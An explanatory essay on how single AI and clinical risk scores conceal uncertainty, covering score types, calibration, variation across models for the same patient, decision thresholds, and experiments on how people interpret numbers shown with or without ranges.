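# How single numerical risk scores from AI systems affect human judgement of uncertainty

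## What does a risk score say, and what does it leave out?

A risk score is one number that summarises how likely or how severe a bad outcome is for a case. Hospitals use risk scores to spot patients who may soon deteriorate, child-protection services to screen reports about children, housing programmes to order their waiting lists, and aid agencies to compare crises. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, also covers lending and bail, where the score is the chance that a borrower will default or a defendant will fail to appear in court. Most of these scores are used for triage, which means deciding which cases get scarce attention or resources first. Statisticians have usually built such scores from past records, one outcome at a time. A language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a request, will now give a score or a ranking for almost any case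 a user describes.

A risk score such as 71 doesn't show the complications that most cases have, such as a missing blood test, two informants who disagree, or data from a hospital that treats a different kind of patient. How much a reader can learn from the score depends first on what kind of number it is, and people often get that wrong.

### Probability, percentile, points and label

CRASH is a calculator that estimates risk for patients with traumatic brain injury. In an example from Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, it gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% probability of death or severe disability within six months. If the model is right, about 59 of every 100 patients with the same recorded characteristics will have that outcome. Even a probability can be unclear. Cen and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of rain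 could mean rain for a fifth of the day, on a fifth of such days, or over a fifth of the city. They also say that developers often call a neural network's output a probability merely because it lies between 0 and 1.

A percentile ranks a case against other cases. American transplant teams use one called the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI). The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) explains in *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) that a kidney with a KDPI of 90% has a higher relative risk of failure than 90% of recovered kidneys. This does not mean the kidney has a 90% chance of failing. Kidneys with a KDPI above 85% work for more than five and a half years on average, according to HRSA's *Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) Guide for Clinicians*. The same guide describes the index as a summary of the "likelihood of graft failure",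 which makes it easy to mistake the percentile for a probability.

Many people mistake a percentile for a probability. *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool* tested how people understand polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects, for alcohol use disorder. In the control group, 85.3% understood that an above-average score meant an above-average chance, but 77.1% wrongly agreed that a score above the 75th percentile meant a chance of over 75%. In the interviews for *Patient and provider perspectives on polygenic risk scores*, one patient took the 99th percentile to mean a 99% chance. Both studies measured comprehension, so neither result shows what people would decide.

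A points-based risk score is a sum, not a probability. According to GPnotebook, the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to detect deterioration, gives 0 to 3 points for each vital sign and 2 more if the patient needs oxygen, for a total of 0 to 20. A score of 7 does not mean a 7% risk, and a score of 10 need not mean twice the danger of 5. The total also doesn't show which signs contributed to it. Three slightly abnormal signs and one extreme sign can both add up to 3, so the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) has a separate rule that calls for an urgent response when any single sign scores 3.

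Labels such as "high risk" depend on thresholds, the scores at which the label or recommended action changes. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the 2026 American guideline on blood lipids, which defines "high" as a risk of at least 10% over ten years of a heart attack, stroke or related event, and "intermediate" as 5% to just under 10%. Someone at 9.9% therefore shares a label with someone at 5.1%, but not with someone at 10.1%. The level of risk described as "high" also differs between scales. In *Changing Etiological Patterns and Predictors of In-Hospital Mortality in Decompensated Cirrhosis*, an exploratory score put patients with 5 to 7 points in its "high risk" group, and 45.7% of that group died in hospital.

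### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the estimate

Even if the 59% from CRASH were exactly right, the doctor would not know whether this patient was among the 59 in 100 who have the predicted outcome. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even with the best possible model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it with a fair coin. After enough tosses, an observer knows that the coin is fair but still cannot predict the next toss any better than before.

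Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk estimate itself, from limited data, modelling choices or use in a new setting. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Another sample of patients from the same hospital would have produced somewhat different coefficients. A different team might have used decision trees instead of regression. Doctors in Rome may also use a model developed on patients in Leuven, even though the mix of cases differs and they may take measurements differently. Each of these differences would change the estimated risk for the same woman, sometimes by a lot.

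Barreñada and colleagues explain that a patient's "own" risk is really the frequency of the outcome in a subgroup that shares certain recorded features. Everyone belongs to indefinitely many subgroups, and adding a feature changes the subgroup and can change the risk. The score therefore depends on which features somebody chose to define the group.

An uncertainty interval is a range of values for an estimate that is compatible with the data and the model's assumptions. CRASH gives the 54-year-old a risk of 59%, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, shows no interval, and Riley and colleagues report that the same is true of most clinical models. A score of 59% shown alone would look the same if the interval ran from 8% to 89%. Even when an interval is shown, it usually covers only chance variation in the sample, not uncertainty from the choice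 of model or hospital.

What a risk score leaves out depends on its form. A probability expresses aleatoric uncertainty, since a 59% chance that an event will happen implies a 41% chance that it won't, but it doesn't show how certain the 59% estimate is. A percentile, points total or label alone shows neither. Some statisticians see little need to put an interval around a probability in a consultation, partly because the patient already has one layer of uncertainty to absorb. Riley and colleagues favour reporting intervals, but concede that a second layer may often complicate matters without any benefit.

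A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies across many cases. For example, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, that were almost equally good at distinguishing people who went on to have an event from people who did not. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20% risk, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

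A model that is well calibrated in one place may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models at 47 other children's hospitals and found that one was adequately calibrated at 3 of them and the other two at 9 each. Calibration is also a property of groups, so a model that gave every patient the ward's average risk would be well calibrated but useless for triage. Barreñada and colleagues note that calibration gives no information about how uncertain a single patient's estimate is.

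### Two patients, 71 and 68

Ranking patients by score puts one ahead of another even when their scores differ only slightly. Suppose two patients have scores of 71 and 68, where a higher score means greater need, and each score has a standard error of 5. This means that a score typically differs from the patient's true value (the one that a model with unlimited data would give) by about 5 points. If the errors are normal and independent, and nobody knows anything else about the patients, there is about a one in three chance that the patient with 68 is the one in greater need.

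The observed gap is 71 − 68 = 3 points. The errors in both scores affect the gap, so its standard error is √(5² + 5²) = √50 ≈ 7.07, which puts the gap 3 / 7.07 ≈ 0.42 standard errors above zero. A normal variable falls more than 0.42 standard errors below its mean about 34% of the time, so the chance that the true order is the reverse of the printed one is about 34%.

The list nevertheless ranks one patient first and the other second. Their scores would have to differ by almost 12 points for the chance of a reversal to drop to 5%.

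The 34% chance of a reversal depends on the assumptions. If both scores come from one model and tend to err in the same direction, part of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance falls to about 27%. If patients on this ward are known to differ little from one another, the chance rises towards 50%.

The uncertainty discussed so far is epistemic, and aleatoric uncertainty adds to it. Even a perfect ranking would barely distinguish the patients who scored 71 and 68. Suppose these scores are percentages, both are exactly right, and the two outcomes are independent. The chance that only the first patient has the bad outcome is then 0.71 × 0.32, or about 23%, and the chance that only the second has it is 0.68 × 0.29, or about 20%.

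### Displacement of uncertainty

A single risk score may lead people to give uncertainty less weight than they would have without the score, an effect called displacement of uncertainty. People are often overconfident even without a score, so overconfidence alone is not evidence of displacement. Displacement can be divided into three steps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Some displays omit the uncertainty in a risk score, which anyone can check by looking at the screen. CRASH shows the uncertainty, but IMPACT does not.

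*The reader believes that the estimate is more certain than it is.* Researchers can't tell from the display alone whether a reader makes this error, because an experienced nurse may know that scores of 71 and 68 are close to a tie. They have to ask her, for instance, how likely it is that the patient who scored 68 is in greater need. An answer of 5% would mean that she has taken the ranking too literally, while 35% would mean that she has allowed for the uncertainty the display left out. To show that the score caused the error, a study also needs readers who judged the same patients without it.

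*The reader knows about the uncertainty but doesn't act on it.* The nurse who answers 35% may still work straight down the list, because the protocol tells her to or because nobody has time to reopen the files. To detect this, researchers must measure what she believes and then give her a decision in which the uncertainty ought to matter, which it doesn't in many decisions. With one free bed and nothing else to go on, the patient with 71 should get it, since 66% is higher than 34%. If a further test could distinguish between the two patients within ten minutes, going straight down the list might well be a mistake.

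Most studies record what people decide, which is easier to observe. Reliance is how far a person's decision moves towards a score or advice. If a doctor would have put a patient's risk at 40% but settles on 50% after seeing a score of 60%, the doctor has moved halfway towards the score. For choices between fixed options, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own choice.

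Automation bias is narrower. It means following a system's output when other available evidence shows that the output is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong; for very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, so readings without AI are a better baseline. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes that comparison. When the AI flagged aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced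 readers called 23.3% of scans unremarkable, against 63.3% without AI, while the rate for very experienced readers did not change.

In these experiments, people gave up correct answers, but the results do not show how certain they felt. A radiologist who accepts a wrong category may be sure of it, or may doubt it and defer anyway.

A change in decisions after a hospital introduces a score also does not prove displacement. A good score carries information, and a doctor who ignored it would make worse decisions. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition leads to contradictions. In experiments, teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people followed it too little, yet most of the loss comes from people accepting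 its mistakes. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. By this standard, a person over-relies only if they follow the AI more often than that decision-maker would.

Suppose a doctor and a sepsis alert sometimes disagree on a yes-or-no question. The alert is right in 70% of the disagreements, and nothing in the notes helps to tell which. The best policy is to follow the alert every time. A doctor who instead follows it in a random 70% of the disagreements will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. But a doctor who always follows the alert will still be wrong in 30% of the disagreements, and the usual definition of over-reliance would count every one of those errors.

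Even the better standard is based on decisions and their payoffs, so it can miss displacement entirely. One doctor might always follow the alert because she has worked out that a 70% chance of being right is better than a 30% chance, while another always follows it because he has become convinced that it is never wrong. Both rely on the alert the right amount, but only he has lost sight of the uncertainty. The admission records would not show this difference. Asking each doctor how often the alert is wrong would reveal it, as would offering both a cheap second test, which she would order and he would think pointless.

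## How uncertain is one person's score, and when should that change the decision?

An uncertainty interval like the one from CRASH usually reflects only chance variation in the sample of patients used to build the model. Barreñada and colleagues examined how much wider the range becomes when the statistical method, the measurements and the hospital also vary. They built tens of thousands of models for one diagnosis, applied them to the same 100 women, and compared the predictions for each woman.

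### 59,400 models for the same 100 patients

A doctor who finds a suspicious ovarian tumour has to decide whether to refer the woman to a specialist cancer surgeon, based on how likely the tumour is to be malignant. Barreñada and colleagues had records of 1,122 women who had surgery at the University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, between 1999 and 2015. They set aside 100 of them as a test group and used the rest, along with patients from Rome and Malmö, to develop models. Every model used the same six facts: the woman's age, the tumour's size, how much of it was solid tissue, her level of the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether small outgrowths on the tumour had blood flow.

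The researchers then varied almost everything else. They tried 33 ways of modelling, of which 27 were versions of logistic regression and 6 combined many decision trees. They handled the data in 6 ways, pairing two measures of size (diameter or volume) with three methods of filling in missing CA125 values. The training patients could come from any of the 3 hospitals. That makes 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations, each run on 100 random training samples, which gives 59,400 models. They did this for each of three training sample sizes (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients).

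For each woman, they calculated the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her estimated risks (the 95% range). For comparison, they calculated the same range from 100 models that used their preferred method and differed only in the training sample.

| Training patients | Average 95% range, only the sample varied | Average 95% range, everything varied | Decision uncertainty, only the sample varied | Decision uncertainty, everything varied |
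|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, a typical woman's estimated risk hardly depended on which patients were sampled, but it still depended heavily on the other choices. A range of 0.39 means, for example, that a woman's estimated risk is 20% under some models and 59% under others. For one woman, the range covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

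The usual check of a model, its discrimination, would not have revealed this. Discrimination was measured as the chance that a woman with cancer gets a higher estimate than a woman without it, and it averaged 0.92 or 0.93 in every row of the table.

"Decision uncertainty" measures how often the models disagree about what to do. Barreñada and colleagues assumed that a doctor would recommend surgery at a risk of 10% or more, a common threshold for this disease. For each woman, they counted the models on either side of 10% and took the smaller share. If 70 of 100 models put a woman at 10% or above and 30 put her below, her decision uncertainty is 30%. The maximum is 50%, when the models split evenly. The table gives the average over the 100 women, but individual values varied widely, from 0% for some women, on whom every model agreed, to 50% for others.

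The measure counts only disagreement between models, so if they all made the same error about a woman, her decision uncertainty would be zero. It also treats a split between 9% and 11% the same as a split between 2% and 60%, although the choice matters much more in the second case.

### What the 0.39 depends on

The 0.39 is specific to the models Barreñada and colleagues chose, with every combination counted equally. A careful statistician would reject some of these models. Some split age and other continuous measurements at the median, which discards information, and the researchers list needless splitting among the practices that reviewers discourage. One method of filling in a missing CA125 value used the median among patients with the same diagnosis, which a doctor can't do for a new patient who hasn't been diagnosed.

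Some of the resulting models were poor. With 10,000 training patients, discrimination ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models would have led to worse decisions than operating on everyone. The study therefore doesn't show that 59,400 equally good models disagree this much.

Good models disagreed too, though by less. The 27 logistic regressions from Leuven were all of some use for decisions when they had 10,000 training patients, and the average 95% range across them was 0.11. Changing only the hospital, with the preferred method, also gave an average of 0.11. (These figures are not shares of the 0.39. A range across 3 or 27 models will usually be narrower than one across thousands.)

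How much it matters which hospital supplied the training data also depends on where the doctor works. About 37% of the tumours in the Leuven training data were malignant, against 23% in Malmö and 50% in Rome, so models from the three cities start from different base rates. A doctor in Leuven has good reason to use the Leuven model, so the differences between the cities are mostly irrelevant to her, but they add real uncertainty for a doctor in a fourth city who has to use one of the three models.

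Other choices probably made the range too narrow. Barreñada and colleagues used the same six facts in every model, although another team might well have picked different ones. They also tried fewer versions of the tree-based models than of logistic regression. They think their study's limitations mostly made them underestimate the total uncertainty, which seems right for the choices they left out but not for the poor models they included.

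The larger training samples were synthetic because the hospitals had only about 1,000 patients each. The researchers used a program to generate 100,000 patients per hospital, with roughly the same distributions and correlations as the real ones. The 100 test patients were real. The researchers repeated the exercise on real patients with samples of 400 and got the same average range, 0.46, but they had too few real patients to do this with samples of 10,000. Synthetic patients add no information about women in Leuven beyond what the original thousand records contain, so the 0.04 shows how small the sampling variation would be if the synthetic population were the real one.

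Other researchers have found large disagreements with different methods and diseases. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that models of deep vein thrombosis gave highly varying predictions for individuals despite performing about equally well overall. Even one team using one dataset and one method can get different predictions, because training a neural network involves random numbers. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same model repeatedly on the same health records and found that results for individual patients changed significantly while overall performance stayed stable.

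Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much one person's estimated risk varies when a model is retrained 100 times. In a simulation with 500 training patients, a two-layer neural network's estimates for a person whose true risk was between 40% and 50% had a 95% range of 14 percentage points when only the random numbers used in training changed, and 49 points when the training sample changed. The corresponding ranges for standard logistic regression, which was just as accurate overall, were zero and 26 points. Miller and Blume describe the two sources of variation as comparable for neural networks, which overstates this particular result, although 14 points is still a lot of variation from random numbers alone.

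### Intervals for individual patients

Riley and colleagues recommend that every clinical model come with a measure of how uncertain each patient's estimate is. In the bootstrap, the method they describe most fully, the developers draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model from scratch on that sample and apply it to the patient. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the patient's uncertainty interval.

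Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap to two models that predict the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one developed on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. The model developed on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%.

A hospital that adopts somebody else's model usually can't run a bootstrap, because few developers publish what a bootstrap needs. Riley and colleagues suggest that the hospital compare the model's estimates with its own past patients' outcomes. In their example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, the interval for the true risk among patients with an estimated risk of 20% ran from about 25% to 45%, which excludes the model's estimate. Such an interval applies to everyone with the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

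Neither method covers everything that Barreñada and colleagues varied. A bootstrap shows how much a score would have changed with other patients from the same source. In the ovarian study, that variation accounted for a range of only 0.04 with the largest samples. A doctor in another city who saw such a narrow interval could easily become more confident than she should be.

Riley and colleagues want the intervals mainly for clinicians and for people who evaluate a model or decide whether to use it. They do not recommend showing them to every patient. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told them about a consultant who had given a "70% chance of survival" without saying how reliable the figure was. This person thought that knowing the interval might have changed the treatment, but added that the figure's certainty may not matter if only one treatment is available.

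### When the average is enough

When a decision can't wait, decision theory supports acting on the better estimate even if the difference is uncertain. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One gets to the station on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, a difference well within the margin of error. The statistician should still take the first bus, because there is no time to wait for better data and the only alternative is the bus with the worse estimate.

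The same reasoning applies to treatment, with a measure called net benefit. It adds one point for each treated patient who would have had the bad outcome and subtracts a penalty for each patient treated unnecessarily. The penalty comes from the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% or more is in effect saying that one missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments, so each unnecessary treatment costs 1/9 of a point. For a patient with risk p, the expected net benefit of treatment is

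p − (1 − p)/9 = (p − 0.10)/0.90.

Not treating scores zero, so treatment is better whenever p is above 10%.

This formula is linear in p, so when the risk is uncertain, the expected net benefit equals the net benefit at the average risk. A patient with an average risk of 12% has an expected net benefit of 0.02/0.90 ≈ 0.022, whether the interval is narrow or wide. If the only options are to treat now or not to treat, the doctor should therefore treat.

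The decision should use the risk averaged over all the coefficient values that the data allow, though. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation, which uses a single best value for each coefficient, gives 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. The averaged risk is 4.7%, so he should not have it.

The mistake in this case would do little harm. At a true average of 4.7%, a biopsy has a net benefit of (0.047 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ −0.003, a loss equivalent to about three missed cancers per 1,000 such men. Two estimates just on either side of a threshold lead to opposite recommendations, but neither choice is much worse than the other. We therefore can't work out how much harm the 11% decision uncertainty in the ovarian study means for patients without knowing how far the estimates were from 10%.

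Barreñada and colleagues draw a similar conclusion despite the ranges they found. They accept that two models can be equally useful for a population and still recommend opposite treatments for the same woman, but they think usefulness to the population is enough to justify using a model. Vickers and colleagues go further and warn against demanding statistical proof that one strategy is better. Their example is a model that would spare 9 in every 100 men a prostate biopsy. The study would need several times its 600 patients to have a reasonable chance of providing that proof at a 10% threshold, and doctors would go on doing the unnecessary biopsies until then.

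The argument assumes that a decision-maker cares only about the average result. Some people would accept a slightly worse average to avoid a bad surprise, and a health service may worry more about one model that is wrong for everybody than about scattered errors that cancel out. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) takes such preferences into account when assessing an ovarian cancer model called ADNEX. At a threshold of 41%, ADNEX did slightly better than the current test on the best estimate, but the uncertainty might be too great for anyone who is not neutral about risk to justify switching.

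### When a further test could settle the question

Besides treating or not treating, most doctors can order a test, call a colleague or look at the patient again tomorrow. The interval can then matter a great deal, even when two patients have the same average risk.

Suppose the treatment threshold is 10%. Anna's risk is known to be exactly 12%. Beth's is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, which also averages 12%. Without more information, the doctor should treat both, with an expected net benefit of 0.022 each.

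Suppose a test can reveal a patient's true risk. Anna's result will be 12%, and the doctor will treat her as before, so the test adds nothing. Beth's result is equally likely to be 22% or 2%. The doctor will treat her if it is 22%, for a net benefit of 0.12/0.90 ≈ 0.133, and leave her untreated if it is 2%, for a net benefit of zero. The average is 0.067, compared with 0.022 without the test, so the test is worth about 0.044 to Beth.

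Among 100 patients like Beth, the test finds that 50 have a risk of 2%. Leaving these 50 untreated spares 49 people an unnecessary treatment and misses one who needed it. Since nine unnecessary treatments count as much as one missed case, the gain is 49/9 − 1 ≈ 4.4 points per 100 patients. If the test does more harm than that, or costs more, the doctor should skip it and treat everyone.

A test that revealed the outcome rather than the risk would help Anna as much as Beth. The doctor could then treat exactly the 12 in 100 patients who need it, which would raise the net benefit from 0.022 to 0.12. The test would remove all uncertainty about the outcome, and both patients start with the same amount. All of Anna's uncertainty is aleatoric, while part of Beth's is epistemic, and a score of 12% doesn't show this difference.

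Resolving Beth's uncertainty is valuable because her possible risks lie on both sides of the threshold and far from it. If they were 11% and 13%, the doctor would treat her whatever the test found. If they were 9% and 13%, the test could change the decision, but it would be worth only 0.006, because treating someone with a risk of 9% does little harm. Riley and colleagues suggest that doctors look for more information when, say, 60% of a patient's possible risks are on one side of the threshold and 40% on the other. This is a sensible warning sign, but the split alone doesn't show how much harm a wrong decision would do.

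In Miller and Blume's results on real heart attack patients, the threshold was about 7%, and the neural network's estimates varied most for patients whose risk was far higher. Retraining the network could change such a patient's estimate a lot without changing the recommendation.

The threshold also determines how much data a model needs. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes. By the usual standards, developers need at least 453 participants. To give everyone an interval no more than 10 percentage points wide, they would need 9,126. But with a treatment threshold of 6%, 453 seems to be enough, because even the most uncertain group, with a risk of 49%, has an interval of 28% to 70%, which is far above the threshold. If the threshold were 20% because the treatment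 was expensive or had serious side effects, developers would need about 1,224, mainly to get a better estimate for people whose risk is 13%.

Researchers can also estimate the value of removing the uncertainty about a whole model. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) defines the expected value of perfect information as the net benefit that a population loses because nobody knows the model's true coefficients. A similar calculation for ADNEX, in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, puts the loss at no more than three net true positives per 1,000 decisions. That is small next to Beth's 44 per 1,000, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the ADNEX figure comes from uncertainty about how well each strategy performs across all patients, most of whom are not like Beth. Whether this loss justifies another study depends on how many decisions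 the study would improve. With 10,000 decisions a year, the loss could be up to 30 net true positives a year.

### When the clinician disagrees with the score

An interval can matter even if no further test is available, because a clinician often has her own estimate. Suppose an AI system gives a patient 70 on a 100-point scale of need. Before seeing the score, the clinician examined the patient and estimated about 40. Her estimates have a standard error of 10.

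If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The clinician's precision is 1/10² = 0.01. If the AI's standard error is 5, its precision is 1/5² = 0.04, four times hers, and the combined estimate is

(0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 40) / 0.05 = 64.

If the AI's standard error is 20, its precision is 1/20² = 0.0025, a quarter of hers, and the combined estimate is

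(0.0025 × 70 + 0.01 × 40) / 0.0125 = 46.

The score is 70 in both cases, but if patients with a need of 55 or more get a bed, this patient gets one only in the first. A clinician who doesn't know how precise the AI is might choose the midpoint, 55, which is 9 points too low in the first case and 9 points too high in the second.

The rule that the average is enough for a simple choice still holds. The doctor acts on the average, but she needs the standard errors to work it out.

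The standard error also shows whether the disagreement is a warning. The two estimates are 30 points apart. If the AI's standard error is 20, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so it needs no further explanation. If the standard error is 5, such a gap would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A specific cause is then more likely, such as a mistyped blood pressure or a fact that only the clinician knows, and she would do better to look for it than to write down 64.

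Independence is a strong assumption, because the clinician and the AI may both have relied on the same incomplete notes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combined estimate is 70 when the AI's standard error is 5, and 40 when it is 20. In both cases, the less precise estimate should get no weight. If the clinician sees the 70 before she forms her own view, her estimate may already include part of it, and combining the two would count the AI's estimate twice.

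### When only the top few get help

Triage often means choosing the highest-scoring cases from a long list. A case can reach the top because its need is great or because its score is too high, and both tend to be partly true of the top cases.

If ten patients all have a true need of 60 and receive unbiased scores with a standard error of 5, the highest score will be about 67.7 on average, and the top three will average about 65.3. Anyone who picks the top three will therefore expect more need than there is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever people take uncertain estimates at face value and choose the best, and that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

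They recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose patients' need on a ward averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. This average can serve as a second opinion with a standard error of 10, and precision weighting works as it did for the clinician. A score of 75 with a standard error of 5 is corrected to 70, and a score of 80 with a standard error of 10 is corrected to 65. The correction therefore moves the patient who scored 75 ahead of the patient who scored 80.

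If all the scores had the same standard error, the correction would lower the high ones but leave the order unchanged, so the same people would get the beds. The order changes only when some scores are less certain than others. Scores often differ in this way, because models give less certain estimates for people who are rare in the data. Riley and colleagues calculated how wide the intervals would be for a kidney injury model developed on 795 intensive care patients. The average width was 13 percentage points for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. Because their scores are noisier, patients from the smaller groups would be more likely to end up near the top or bottom of a list by mistake.

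However, the correction pulls the least certain scores most strongly towards the average, so a patient from a small group who really is in great need will move down the list because the developers had too little data on people like her. Somebody also has to decide whether to use the average for the whole ward or for her own group, and that choice can change her place on the list.

When probabilities are well calibrated, even the highest scores on a list aren't overestimates on average, so they don't need correcting downward. But many models aren't well calibrated where people use them. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19, 545 of which were at high risk of bias and so probably gave poorly calibrated risk estimates.

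Overestimation at the top can also make a useless programme look effective. In the example of the ten identical patients, suppose a hospital gives the top three extra care and scores them again a week later, using fresh measurements with independent errors. Their average will fall from about 65 to about 60 even if the care did nothing. To find out whether the care helped, the hospital would need to compare them with patients who had similar first scores but didn't receive it.

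## What do people infer when a number comes without its uncertainty?

A clinician who sees only a score of 70 can't tell whether its standard error is 5 or 20. She might treat the 70 as exact, or assume it is as rough as most such numbers are. Psychologists have studied both possibilities with weather forecasts, sports predictions and medical statistics. In many of their experiments, some people see a number alone (a bare number) and others see the same number with its uncertainty.

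### Precision as a sign of confidence

People usually read round numbers as approximate, according to *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, and speakers often round when they don't know the exact figure. Someone who says "2,611 miles" rather than "2,600 miles" may therefore seem to know more. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in 2014 and found that participants judged people to be more confident when their answers had more significant digits, as InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of items after hearing suggestions such as $60 or $63 from an audience. When choosing advisers for later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise estimates.

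Extreme probabilities can have a similar effect. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought the adviser was.

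When a person gives a number, its precision is informative. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information beyond people's stated confidence. But a computer program prints 71 rather than rounding to 70 because its designer chose to show whole numbers, and it prints just as many digits for a patient with half her tests missing as for one with a complete record.

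It isn't clear that computed risks mislead readers in this way. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable and Recalled* found that extra decimal places made a medical risk estimate less believable, and also made the risk seem smaller. Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle, summarised in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, may explain this. Under the principle, an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome allows, and a source that claims more precision loses credibility, so people might accept 71% but doubt 71.3%.

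These experiments measured how confident, knowledgeable or believable a source seemed. A reader can find an estimate of 71% believable and still think the true figure could easily be 60%.

### The error that people expect in a weather forecast

Few people take a single-value weather forecast literally. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2008) reports a survey of the American public in which 95% of respondents inferred some uncertainty in a forecast that stated none. Joslyn and Savelli found in 2010 that most people expect such forecasts to be somewhat wrong. People also know that forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and that some kinds of weather are harder to predict than others.

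People have had plenty of practice judging how uncertain weather forecasts are, since anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. They get much less practice with risk scores. If a nurse sends a patient with a score of 71 to intensive care and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the score was too high or the treatment worked.

People who know that a forecast is uncertain may still not know how uncertain it is. In Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009), people deciding whether to protect roads against ice made more economically rational decisions when the forecasts included uncertainty. When people had a single-value forecast and could choose to use the uncertainty too, 85% did. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) also reported better decisions with uncertainty forecasts, and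 found that forecast errors had less effect.

Decisions improved when the forecast's uncertainty was stated, which suggests that people had been assuming the wrong amount. They could have assumed too little or too much, since learning the true uncertainty would improve decisions in either case.

### Advice with and without a range

If bare numbers are persuasive because they look certain, adding a range should make people follow them less. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in 12 online experiments with 17,615 people in total. Ten were about sport, one was about deaths from Covid-19, and one was about how 100 other people had answered a survey. Participants made their own predictions, then saw those of a statistical model or a human adviser. They could earn more money by being accurate.

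In the largest experiment, 3,842 people predicted the total points in American football games. Some saw only the model's best prediction, for example 45 points. Others also saw a range, for example a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People chose the model's prediction over their own in 30.4% of cases without the range and 33.1% with it.

The range increased reliance in 11 of the 12 experiments, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. In the survey experiment, the share of choices that went to the adviser rose from about 35% to 41%. In the Covid-19 experiment, people moved 48% of the way from their own number to the model's without a range, and 52% with one.

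Participants in the survey experiment also rated how accurate the adviser's prediction seemed, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.37 for a bare number, 5.67 with a 75% range and 5.77 with a 95% range, although the predictions themselves were the same. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people know these events are uncertain and find an adviser more credible for admitting it.

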